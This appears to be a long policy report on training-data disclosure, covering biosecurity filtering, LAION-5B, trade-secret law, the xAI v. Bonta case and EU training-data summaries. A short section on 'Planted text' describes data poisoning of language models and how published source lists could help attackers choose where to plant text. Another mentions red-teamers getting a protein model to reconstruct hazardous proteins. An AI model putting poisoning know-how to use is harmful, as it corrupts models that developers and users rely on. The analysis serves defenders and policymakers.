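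Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security content scattered through the general data and to security exercises in a later round of training by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel and gave the model three attempts at each.

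With the removal, the share of tasks the model could not solve doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this effect is small compared with the model's gain over the previous version. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous version's score as 33.3 per cent, so the rest of the new training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. The removal was also not quite a test of filtering pre-training data, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its first stage of training.

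Hacking may be harder to filter out than virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model gets from a few documents, but fails on general tendencies such as rudeness, which it can pick up anywhere. The ability to find flaws in a program seems to fall between the two, because it draws on ordinary programming skill that no developer wants to remove. If so, the biosecurity assessor would learn more than her colleague from an account of what a developer filtered out.

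#### Models trained on genes and proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, and the evidence is mixed on whether removing risky sequences from their training data limits what they can do. The developers of Evo 2 trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also removed sequences they considered risky, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that red-teamers still got it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from fragments in a large fraction of attempts. So even when a developer truthfully discloses that it excluded certain sequences, its model may still be able to produce them.

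### What a developer can publish

The details an assessor wants differ a lot in how much they would help somebody with bad intentions.

| Detail | What an assessor learns | What it offers someone who means harm |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists, and its broad subjects | Whether the developer considered the risk | Almost nothing |
| Share of documents removed | How sweeping the filter is | Almost nothing |
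| Test scores with and without the filter | Whether it worked | A hint about which model to choose |
| Kinds of source, such as life-science journals | Where to look for hazards | Very little |
| Names of specialised sources | Which hazards to test for | Places to read, or to plant text |
| Exact rules and word lists | Where the gaps are | What specialists fear, and how to get text past the filter |
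| Documents removed | What the filter wrongly discards | A ready-made collection |
| Documents missed | What danger remains | A short reading list |

The documents a developer filters out of its training data can be more dangerous than they look. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to retrain a model can also train it for longer, so the obstacle is a lack of good training material. The team that built the biology questions and papers used in their study reported spending over $200,000 on them and on companion sets for other subjects. A developer that published everything its filter caught might save someone the work of assembling such material.

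How much publishing the discarded documents would reveal depends on the filter. A word list that discards 8.42 per cent of the invented developer's data removes 842 million documents. If these include nearly all the 10,000 hazardous ones, about one in 85,000 is hazardous, which is only 12 times the concentration in the original data. If a more precise filter discarded 20,000 documents to catch the same 10,000, half of them would be hazardous. The case for keeping a filter's output secret therefore grows stronger as the filter becomes more precise. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filter's output "in an abundance of caution", but this precaution has limits because they published the filter's code and their text came largely from a public collection.

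Test scores are the most useful of the safe details, though they carry a slight attention hazard. Constantin reports that Moonshot scored a rival's open model at 85.7 per cent on its hacking test. That score might lead a criminal to choose the rival's model, but a criminal could also try both models. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison. The main obstacle is the cost of training a model twice, which a developer could reduce by comparing smaller models, as long as it disclosed this.

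Few developers had published such details when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025. Several mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what it had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the result. Saying how much they filtered and how they judged the result would have been safe, so fear of helping terrorists doesn't explain why they left this out. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of the study, blamed competition and worry about copyright. Chen and colleagues later described their classifiers and published the measured effect without printing their list of hazardous names. They also gave the cut-off score, 0.939, which is useless without the classifier. The EU's form requires none of this, because its question about illegal content doesn't cover lawful science.

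The danger of a disclosure also depends on what it adds to common knowledge, so the table can't be applied mechanically. *Beyond sequence similarity*, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, makes this point about well-known toxins, which the literature already describes so fully that a little more data adds minimal risk. By the same reasoning, a developer adds no risk by naming a leading virology journal among its sources, because anyone interested in viruses already knows where to find it.

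### Grading biological data by risk

Developers have to decide for themselves which training data is hazardous. In *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026), Johns Hopkins researcher Jassi Pannu says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is risky, so some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data. Two developers can therefore both report that they "filtered hazardous biology" when they have removed quite different data.

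Crook and Pannu (2026) propose a common scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. The level of a type of data depends on how much it would be expected to help a model trained on it acquire dangerous abilities, such as designing a more transmissible virus. Each level has its own restrictions, and newly created data has separate rules. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal to a wider audience in the journal *Science*. It follows an appeal that more than 100 researchers made after a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

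Grading by type of data makes scientific sense. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* says that models are still limited more by functional data, meaning measurements of what a gene or protein does, than by plain sequences. A scale can therefore restrict a small amount of functional data and leave most sequences open. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to keep their access, and objects mainly to posting the riskiest data for anonymous download.

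A shared scale would also make disclosure easier, though that is not its main purpose. A developer could tell assessors a good deal, without naming any dataset, by stating publicly that it had used no data above a certain level. However, the statement would cover only graded data, and language models are also trained on ungraded material such as forum posts and textbook chapters.

Critics doubt that restrictions would achieve much or that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts think leaving out pathogen data would not greatly limit dangerous abilities, because methods for designing proteins often rely on unrelated or widely available data. People can also add the missing data to an open model later. Meanwhile, the World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and fighting epidemics. *Would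 data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the hard case of an outbreak in which thousands of laboratories need data on a new virus within days. A scale that applied mainly to functional data would do less damage in that case than a ban on sharing genomes, but it would still need a quick way to grant exceptions.

Grading creates its own attention hazard, because a public catalogue that marks the top level shows which data is most worth stealing. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, faces a similar problem. It sorts biological topics into three sets and recommends that developers exclude the narrowest, which covers a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge, from training altogether. Even biosecurity specialists need extra vetting to see that set. The grading scale can be public as long as it describes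 types of data in general terms, but the catalogue probably can't be.

### LAION-5B

The image collection LAION-5B is the best-known case in which openness both exposed a hazard and spread it. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of more than 5 billion captions and web addresses of pictures. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the addresses led to images of child sexual abuse. Because the list was public, he could check the pictures without LAION's permission. He compared them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which child-protection organisations keep for this purpose, and outside specialists confirmed that about a thousand were abuse images. LAION took the collection offline and released a cleaned version the following year.

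The same list had been available to everyone else since 2022. People who downloaded the pictures to train a model also downloaded illegal ones, probably without knowing it, and anyone looking for such images could search the list for them. Thiel's report then made their presence public. He limited the damage by giving the addresses to child-protection organisations and publishing only the numbers, which is roughly the distinction made for hazardous text in the table above.

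Publishing the list let outsiders check LAION's data, so the risk of misuse doesn't mean LAION should have kept it private. Companies with private image collections crawl the same web, and their data may well contain the same pictures, but nobody outside can find out. LAION looked worse than those companies partly because outsiders could check its data. A list of domain names, like the one in the EU's summary, would not have given anyone an index to the pictures, but Thiel could not have used it to find individual pictures either. The fingerprints would work equally well on a private collection if the owner agreed to run the comparison.

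### Planted text

A list of sources can also help someone tamper with the next model. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small amount of planted text can be enough, and that the amount needed did not grow in proportion to the size of the training data. They mostly planted simple faults, so it is less clear how much text a subtler change would require.

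An attacker who knows which sources a developer uses has a better idea of where to plant text. Attackers can already assume that developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so a published list that confirms it helps them little. The name of a small specialised collection that few people monitor would help them more, but the biosecurity assessor would also want names like that. The EU's summary mostly avoids the problem because it names only the larger sources and comes out after training, although developers tend to reuse sources, so it could still help someone target a later model.

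Defenders can use these lists too. When someone discovers planted text on a website, they can check developers' published lists to see which models may have learned from it. Without the lists, each developer has to hear about the problem and check its own data, and its customers have to trust that it did.

### Is secrecy good protection?

Computer-security researchers have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design. They accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's job somewhat harder. But secrecy becomes a problem when it is the main defence, because it creates false confidence and keeps away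 the people who would have found the flaws.

Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the company first and publish after it has had time to issue a fix. Hall and colleagues think AI needs similar customs. Many AI companies' terms of use forbid or discourage the research that would find flaws in their models, much as software companies once threatened people who reported bugs.

Kerckhoffs's test, whether a system stays secure when its design is public, is a good one to apply to a data filter. The filter of O'Brien and colleagues passes fairly well, because publishing its code didn't put the filtered material into the model. Someone who reads the word list after training can see what is missing, but the list doesn't make it easier to add back. The filter does less well against people who see the list before training, because they can word a document to get past it. A developer can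 therefore be more open about a filter it has retired than about one it is still using.

The LAION case fits the argument for many eyes, at least in part, because Thiel found what LAION's staff had not found before releasing the list. But the list had been public for over a year when he found it, and publication only helps if someone with the right tools looks.

In other respects, training data is unlike a cipher. A cipher's designer keeps only a short key secret, publishes the rest, and changes the key if it leaks. Hall and colleagues point out that an AI system's design can't be separated from its private contents in this way, because the training data is both. Researchers need the data to fully understand the model, but publishing it exposes whatever is in it.

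They see another difference in the measures that developers aim for. When people know which score decides whether something passes, they work to raise that score, and it stops meaning much. Ciphers don't have this problem, since knowing how a cipher works doesn't make it less effective. For a filter, this is a reason to publish test results but withhold some of the test documents.

The biggest difference is whether a flaw can be fixed after someone finds it. A software company can send out a fix within days, and the published flaw soon threatens only people who haven't installed it. Nobody can fix a virus, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues mention the researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI for this reason. Waiting to publish a flaw until the fix is out works only if there will be a fix.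 It may never be safe to publish the list of the 100 hazardous documents that the invented developer's filter missed.

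## Is the make-up of training data a trade secret?

Developers who withhold details of their training data usually argue that rivals would copy them, and that the make-up of the data is therefore a trade secret. But trade secret law protects particular pieces of information, so the share of the data that came from a source may qualify even if the source's name does not.

### What the law protects

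American and European law apply much the same test for a trade secret. The information must be secret and commercially valuable, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, adds that the secret must give its owner an advantage over competitors. Trade secret law does not stop a competitor from working out the same information independently.

A selection of public facts can qualify as a trade secret. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, quotes a California federal court's view that public information from different sources "when combined in a novel way can be a trade secret". The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components that people in the field already know. A developer's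 choice of datasets might therefore be a trade secret even if all the datasets are public.

Developers can easily show that they took reasonable steps to keep the make-up of their training data secret. At xAI, employees sign confidentiality clauses, see only the datasets they need and lose access when a project ends, and the company practices responding to break-ins. Any large developer could probably say the same. But these steps don't show that the information is valuable, so most of the argument is about whether it is.

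To qualify as a trade secret, information must be valuable because competitors don't know it. A developer that downloaded novels from a pirate library has a strong reason to hide this, but its rivals already know about the library. The developer wants to avoid being sued by the novelists, and trade secret law probably doesn't protect secrecy that is valuable only for that reason.

### Six kinds of detail

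The names of well-known public datasets have the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. Every competitor knows about Common Crawl and can download it, so confirming its use reveals almost nothing. But a developer may have gained an advantage just by noticing an obscure dataset. xAI argues that everyone looking for legal data thinks of the courts' own websites, while fewer developers might use Justia, a free legal website, or the Government Publishing Office. Justia is a poor example because it is not obscure. If a source really is overlooked, though, its name can be very valuable because the data is free, and a rival who learns the name can start downloading immediately.

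The fact that a developer crawled a particular domain is not very secret either. The site's owner can see the crawler in the server logs if the crawler identifies itself, and rivals would crawl the big sites anyway. A complete list is more valuable because the hypothetical developer's 5 million domains would show a rival which small sites were worth crawling. No individual site owner could have given the rival that information.

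Licensing partners often announce their deals in press releases, and the partner's name can't be a secret after that. The name of a partner in an unannounced deal has a better claim to secrecy, because a rival that learned it could approach the same publisher. If the deal is exclusive, the rival can't buy the data, so the name is less useful to it. Prices and contract terms have a stronger claim than names, since they would help both rivals and other publishers in negotiations.

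The proportions in which a developer mixes its sources are probably the best candidate for protection. Suppose the invented developer trained 200 small trial models, at $50,000 each, to find the best balance of books, code and web pages. If it published the exact proportions, a rival could read the result of that $10 million of work in one line of a table. The rival couldn't just copy the numbers, because the best balance depends on the quality of each source and the model's purpose, but it could skip many of the trials. Publishing broad ranges instead would help the rival much less.

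Some filtering rules are more likely to be trade secrets than others. Every developer removes duplicates, so disclosing that reveals nothing. Exact cut-off scores and custom classifiers may take months of testing to develop, and xAI argues that disclosing its cleaning methods would show rivals which data it thinks improves a model. But a developer that uses published filters, such as the word list Google applied to C4, can't claim those as secrets.

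A developer has a strong claim to trade-secret protection for human-written examples that it paid for and nobody else has. A rival could train on them directly, and neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish them. The writers' pay is much less likely to qualify. The writers know what they earned, recruiters advertise similar work, and secrecy mostly spares the developer embarrassment.

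### Ingredients and recipes

Supporters of disclosure often compare training data to food ingredients. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (July 2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, called California's required summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". Food makers list their ingredients but keep their recipes secret. By analogy, a developer could name its sources and keep the proportions, filters and training methods secret.

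The analogy with food labels is weakest when a developer's skill lies in choosing the sources. Every baker knows to use flour, but a developer chooses from the whole web and everything publishers will sell. If the invented developer tested 3,000 specialised collections and kept 40, the list of 40 would reveal the results of that testing. American food labelling rules make some allowance for this problem, since manufacturers may write "natural flavor" without saying which flavours they chose.

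xAI cites a closer precedent involving cigarettes. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the additives in each brand, in order of quantity. The court thought that such lists would make the brands much easier to copy, and that a state should show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets. The ruling gives xAI only limited support, because California requires no ranking by quantity, and somebody who knows a model's sources still needs the data, the computing power and the other details of how it was trained to reproduce it.

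### California's twelve items

California's governor signed *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (California Legislature, 2024) on 28 September 2024. It required developers to post their first training-data summaries by 1 January 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law) applies this duty to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022, including free ones. Each summary must cover at least twelve items, and xAI treats some of them differently from others in its motion.

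| xAI's position | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Trade secret | Sources or owners of the datasets; how the datasets further the system's purpose; number of data points, in ranges if it likes; types of data points; whether it bought or licensed the datasets |
| Trade secret if the state wants more than "yes" or "no" | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent; personal information; aggregate consumer information; whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data; whether it used synthetic data |
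| Not listed among the secrets | When the data was collected; when the developer first used it |

The top row is odd because whether a company bought or licensed its data is itself a yes-or-no question, and a competitor would learn very little from a "yes" when everyone expects the company to have bought some.

The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to fly aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. LawAI points out that the law has no exception for trade secrets. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it also has no exemption for small companies or open models.

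### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, gave away no secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the state argued xAI had no standing to sue. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed. xAI had plainly disclosed as much as it wanted to, and the state would not promise to leave it alone.

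#### The takings claim

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that this protection can extend to trade secrets. xAI argued that publication would destroy its secrets completely. It wrote that a secret's owner mainly has a right to keep others out, and that California would abolish that right without paying for it.

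As a fallback, xAI relied on the looser test courts use when a regulation only reduces the value of property. One factor is what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested. xAI began building models in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill in January 2024. This argument is stronger for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which came out before the governor signed the law, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, when xAI knew the law would take effect. In *Monsanto*, the company lost on the data it had submitted after Congress made the disclosure rules clear.

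On 4 March 2026 Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had not stated that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had written that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

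xAI could have shown the judge a few real examples without revealing them to competitors, because American courts routinely let companies file details of trade secrets under seal. This option weakens the objection that it is unfair to make a company describe a secret in order to protect it. Until xAI provides such examples, its claim covers ordinary information about its training data as well as any real secrets.

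#### The free-speech claim

xAI also argued that California was forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. It asked for strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. Part of its argument was that legislators wanted to expose biased data and so were trying to influence what its models say.

In the order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which product to use. He therefore applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest without going further than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. He added that the phrase xAI quoted about data "riddled" with biases came from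 a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

The more legislators promote disclosure as a cure for bias, the easier it becomes to accuse them of policing opinions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answer that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will predict weekend traffic badly.

Bernal found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its free-speech claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Evidence might later show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demands more than it needs.

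xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague, since nobody could tell whether a "high-level summary" meant "100 words or 100 pages". The judge replied that a list of twelve items gives a fair idea, and that xAI itself used the supposedly mysterious word "dataset" throughout its complaint.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. Popular AI summarises the arguments. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answers that the company still hasn't identified one specific secret it would have to publish.

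Whether the make-up of training data is a trade secret depends largely on how much detail the state can demand, which remains unclear from the summaries published so far. OpenAI's summary groups its data into public material, partnerships, users and trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad. Neither would help competitors or consumers much. xAI maintains that fuller summaries would be useful only to rivals. This is possible, since rivals have the expertise to interpret them, but xAI can't show it because nobody has written such summaries.

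At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law's twelve items are only a minimum. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose remains in force. Even a win for xAI at this stage would only stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI while the case continues.

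On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The judges may divide AB 2013 in a similar way, for instance by accepting disclosure of the datasets' dates and sizes but hesitating over the explanation of how each dataset serves the system's purpose.

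The other case concerns an Oregon law on drug prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2025, partly because it thought drug companies were too heavily regulated to expect their secrets to stay secret, according to the Supreme Court petition of the industry association PhRMA (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its view (Scherer 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). California can't easily use the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, since hardly any law regulated generative AI when xAI started. Oregon's law also sends the information first to a state agency, which withholds trade secrets unless publishing them is in the public interest. LawAI calls such provisions a "safety valve", which makes a takings claim less likely to succeed but can also reduce transparency.

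### Letting an authority see the secret

European law gives people who ask about their own data some relief from trade secrecy claims. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy.

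The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used the data, and that a formula would not count as one. It also held that a country may not have a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. A company that thinks the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

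This could help the patient who described his illness on a forum. Suppose the developer bought an archive of the forum from a data broker and refuses to name the broker. The patient could complain to the authority, which could read the contract and decide whether the name deserves protection. The judgment was about automated decisions, but the Court relied on a passage of the GDPR that covers the whole right of access, so the same procedure probably applies to questions about sources.

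The procedure also deals with the difficulty Bernal faced. A European company that claims secrecy has to show the supposed secret to somebody neutral, who can reject generalisations after seeing the actual information. But the procedure works for only one person at a time, and only for data about that person, so the novelist, the bias auditor and the biosecurity assessor cannot use it.

The European Commission weighed trade secrecy against disclosure once for all developers, when it designed the form for the public summary. It could have asked for more, because the AI Act doesn't make trade secrecy an absolute bar to disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Directive allows laws that require disclosure in the public interest. Proving that information is a trade secret therefore doesn't by itself entitle a developer to withhold it.

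### Who loses most from secrecy

The details with the best claim to secrecy are mostly ones that rightsholders can do without.

| Detail | Claim to secrecy | Who would miss it most |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known public datasets | Very weak | Rightsholders and data subjects |
| Crawled domains | Weak for one site, stronger for a full list | Rightsholders and data subjects |
| Licensing partners | None once announced, otherwise moderate | Bias auditors and safety assessors |
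| Mixing proportions | Strong | Bias auditors |
| Exact filtering rules | Strong if the developer's own | Bias auditors and safety assessors |
| Human-written examples | Strong | Bias auditors and safety assessors |

A publisher that licensed its archive already knows about the deal. But if the developer leaves the entry for licensed data blank, the biosecurity assessor might not learn that the data includes virology journals, and the bias auditor might not learn that it includes Maltese newspapers.

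A rule that lets developers omit their trade secrets would therefore do the least damage to the purpose that gets the most attention. A novelist would still get most of the site and dataset names she could use, though she might not learn that her book was in a small crawled site or an obscure dataset. An auditor would lose nearly all the information he needs.

Some of this damage is avoidable, because an auditor can often use a number that reveals little of the recipe. For example, a rival could not learn from the hypothetical developer's count of Maltese tokens how much of the data came from books, code or forums. Totals by language, region or subject combine data from different sources, so a competitor would have trouble using them to work out the recipe. The developer could also show the auditor more under a duty of confidence, since information remains secret if its recipient must keep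 it confidential.

### When rivals are supposed to benefit

Trade secret law treats a competitor's gain as the harm to prevent, but people who want disclosure to promote competition see that gain as part of its purpose. The Commission's notice names competing companies among the summary's intended readers, and Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can disrupt the "information monopolies" of large technology companies. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, has joined a brief defending California's law.

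The case for helping rivals through disclosure is fairly strong in an industry that few can afford to enter. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cite a forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Newcomers can't repeat hundreds of trial runs to rediscover what the leaders already know, and the public may gain from cheaper models if newcomers don't have to.

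However, disclosure might help the richest developers more than newcomers. If a developer reveals that it licensed an unusually good archive, its richest competitors are best able to buy the same archive. A late entrant with one clever source of data may have more to lose from publication than a company with dozens, and xAI itself started years after OpenAI and Google. Developers would also have less reason to test thousands of collections if everybody else could read the results. Patent law addresses this problem by giving inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing, but disclosure laws offer developers nothing comparable.

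Courts may not welcome the competition argument either. xAI says that competitors are the main beneficiaries of AB 2013, and that transferring its secrets to them isn't a public purpose. If California replied that the law was meant to help competitors, it would partly concede that the summaries contain something valuable to them. In defending the law, the state has mostly talked about consumers.

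Competitors can get some of the information they want without learning the full make-up of a rival's training data. A company that suspects a rival of distilling its model needs only the name of the model that produced the rival's synthetic data, which the EU's form already requires. The rival may well prefer to keep that name secret, but the company would learn only that the rival had copied its work, which it could hardly use to compete unfairly.

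## Why would a developer publish evidence that could be used against it?

A developer that names a pirated book collection in its public summary, instead of just writing "books", helps every author in the collection to sue. Lawsuits therefore give developers a reason to be vague even about data that no competitor would want. Orr writes that copyright litigation has encouraged developers to be opaque about how they make their datasets and what is in them.

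### Candour and its readers

The biosecurity assessor wants an honest account of the developer's mistakes, such as the 100 hazardous documents its filter missed, and she has no plans to sue. But she reads the same public document as the novelist, who may well sue. The developer's lawyers will check every sentence for anything the novelist could use against the developer, so the assessor will see only the wording they approve.

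The fear of lawsuits most discourages frank statements about known faults. Suppose an engineer writes that 4 per cent of the book data came from a pirate library and that the next model won't use it. An auditor would take this as a sign that the company monitors its data, but a copyright lawyer would treat it as an admission, and perhaps as proof that the company knowingly infringed. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with a normal maximum of $30,000. Disclosing safety information carries a similar risk. If a developer reports a gap in its filter and somebody later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will quote the report. A developer that never looked for gaps has nothing to report, so the fear of lawsuits can discourage checking as well as disclosure.

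Copyright worries may already be keeping safety information from the public, as Stella Biderman's explanation for developers' silence about their filters suggests.

Keeping training data secret mostly stops people who lack the evidence or money to sue. In the United States, a plaintiff whose case gets far enough can still make the developer open its datasets, as the newspapers did with OpenAI.

A European case shows how much the missing evidence can matter. Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini, and the court in Budapest asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a model on press articles infringes publishers' rights. On 3 November 2026, the Court's adviser, Szpunar (2026), called the questions about training hypothetical in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on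 the company's articles. He accepted the questions about the chatbot's answers to users, where the use of the articles was easier to presume. The Court doesn't have to follow him, but a publisher that can't show its articles were in the training data may not get a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

### What silence costs

California's AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI reports that California's justice department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the twelve required disclosures as one violation, a developer that posted nothing could owe up to $30,000. The total would be higher if the court counted another way, such as by model or by user.

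Private people can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but Shen and colleagues explain that few will, because a claimant must have lost money as a result of the developer's failure to disclose. An author's loss, if she has one, comes from the training. She also can't collect the penalty, only restitution or a court order, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

The EU's maximum fine is a much more serious threat, at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer the Commission's request for information is a separate offence, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer would fear that restriction more than any fine, but the Commission seems unlikely to impose it over a vague list of websites.

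Copyright claims can cost more than either penalty. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 500,000 pirated books, about $3,000 each, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). California would have to prove 600,000 violations to collect as much. The EU could fine a company that much only if its turnover were at least $50 billion.

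Suppose a developer with a turnover of $10 billion once used a pirated collection. It thinks that naming the collection would raise its chance of a $1.5 billion settlement from 20 to 60 per cent, which adds $600 million to its expected costs. Its largest possible EU fine is $300 million, so silence would be cheaper even if the fine were certain. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude, without the numbers, that a developer may rationally accept the penalty for not disclosing, because disclosure could expose it to worse liability under copyright or privacy law.

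### Who completed the form first

In January 2026, five months after the EU duty took effect, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for every public summary for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. They found four summaries from other developers, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure but a different title.

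The five documents were graded with 242 metrics. Each metric covers one small point, such as whether the developer gave its contact details, and is scored 1, 0.5 or 0. That score is then multiplied by a weight for the metric's importance. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and scores for accessibility and ease of comprehension make up a usefulness grade.

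The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Bria, which makes image generators, got a B+ and an A, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got two B+ grades, and the Polish model Bielik got a B+ and a C+. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered one yes-or-no question about its data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document to be its summary.

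These grades show how well a developer filled in the form, which isn't quite the same as how much a reader learns. The form requires very little about licensed data, so Bria, which trained only on licensed data, could earn an A with a short document. The researchers also couldn't compare the summaries with the training data, so a carefully written false summary might do well. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreement, but that is weaker evidence than agreement between two people scoring separately.

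A later article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), argues that well-funded companies can surely manage what small teams have managed. That is convincing about the workload, but the developers that published nothing were also the ones with the most to lose in court. Small teams have less to fear, since nobody is likely to sue Bria over data it licensed, and the developers of open models tend to rely on datasets that anyone can already inspect.

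OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with very brief descriptions of the training data. Mistral put a section on data in its technical documentation. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that none of these came close to the detail the form requires. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies took advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the AI Office could not yet punish anyone.

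### What the large developers have published since

All six have now published at least one summary, and several appeared just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July and its summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July, although AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) had already evaluated an earlier version of the GPT-5.5 summary. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI's first summary, for Grok 4.5, puts the model in the top size range for text, images, audio and video. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines made a difference, since neither the form nor the duty had changed for a year.

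The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept grading. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by the start of December. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives these grades, among others:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
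| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

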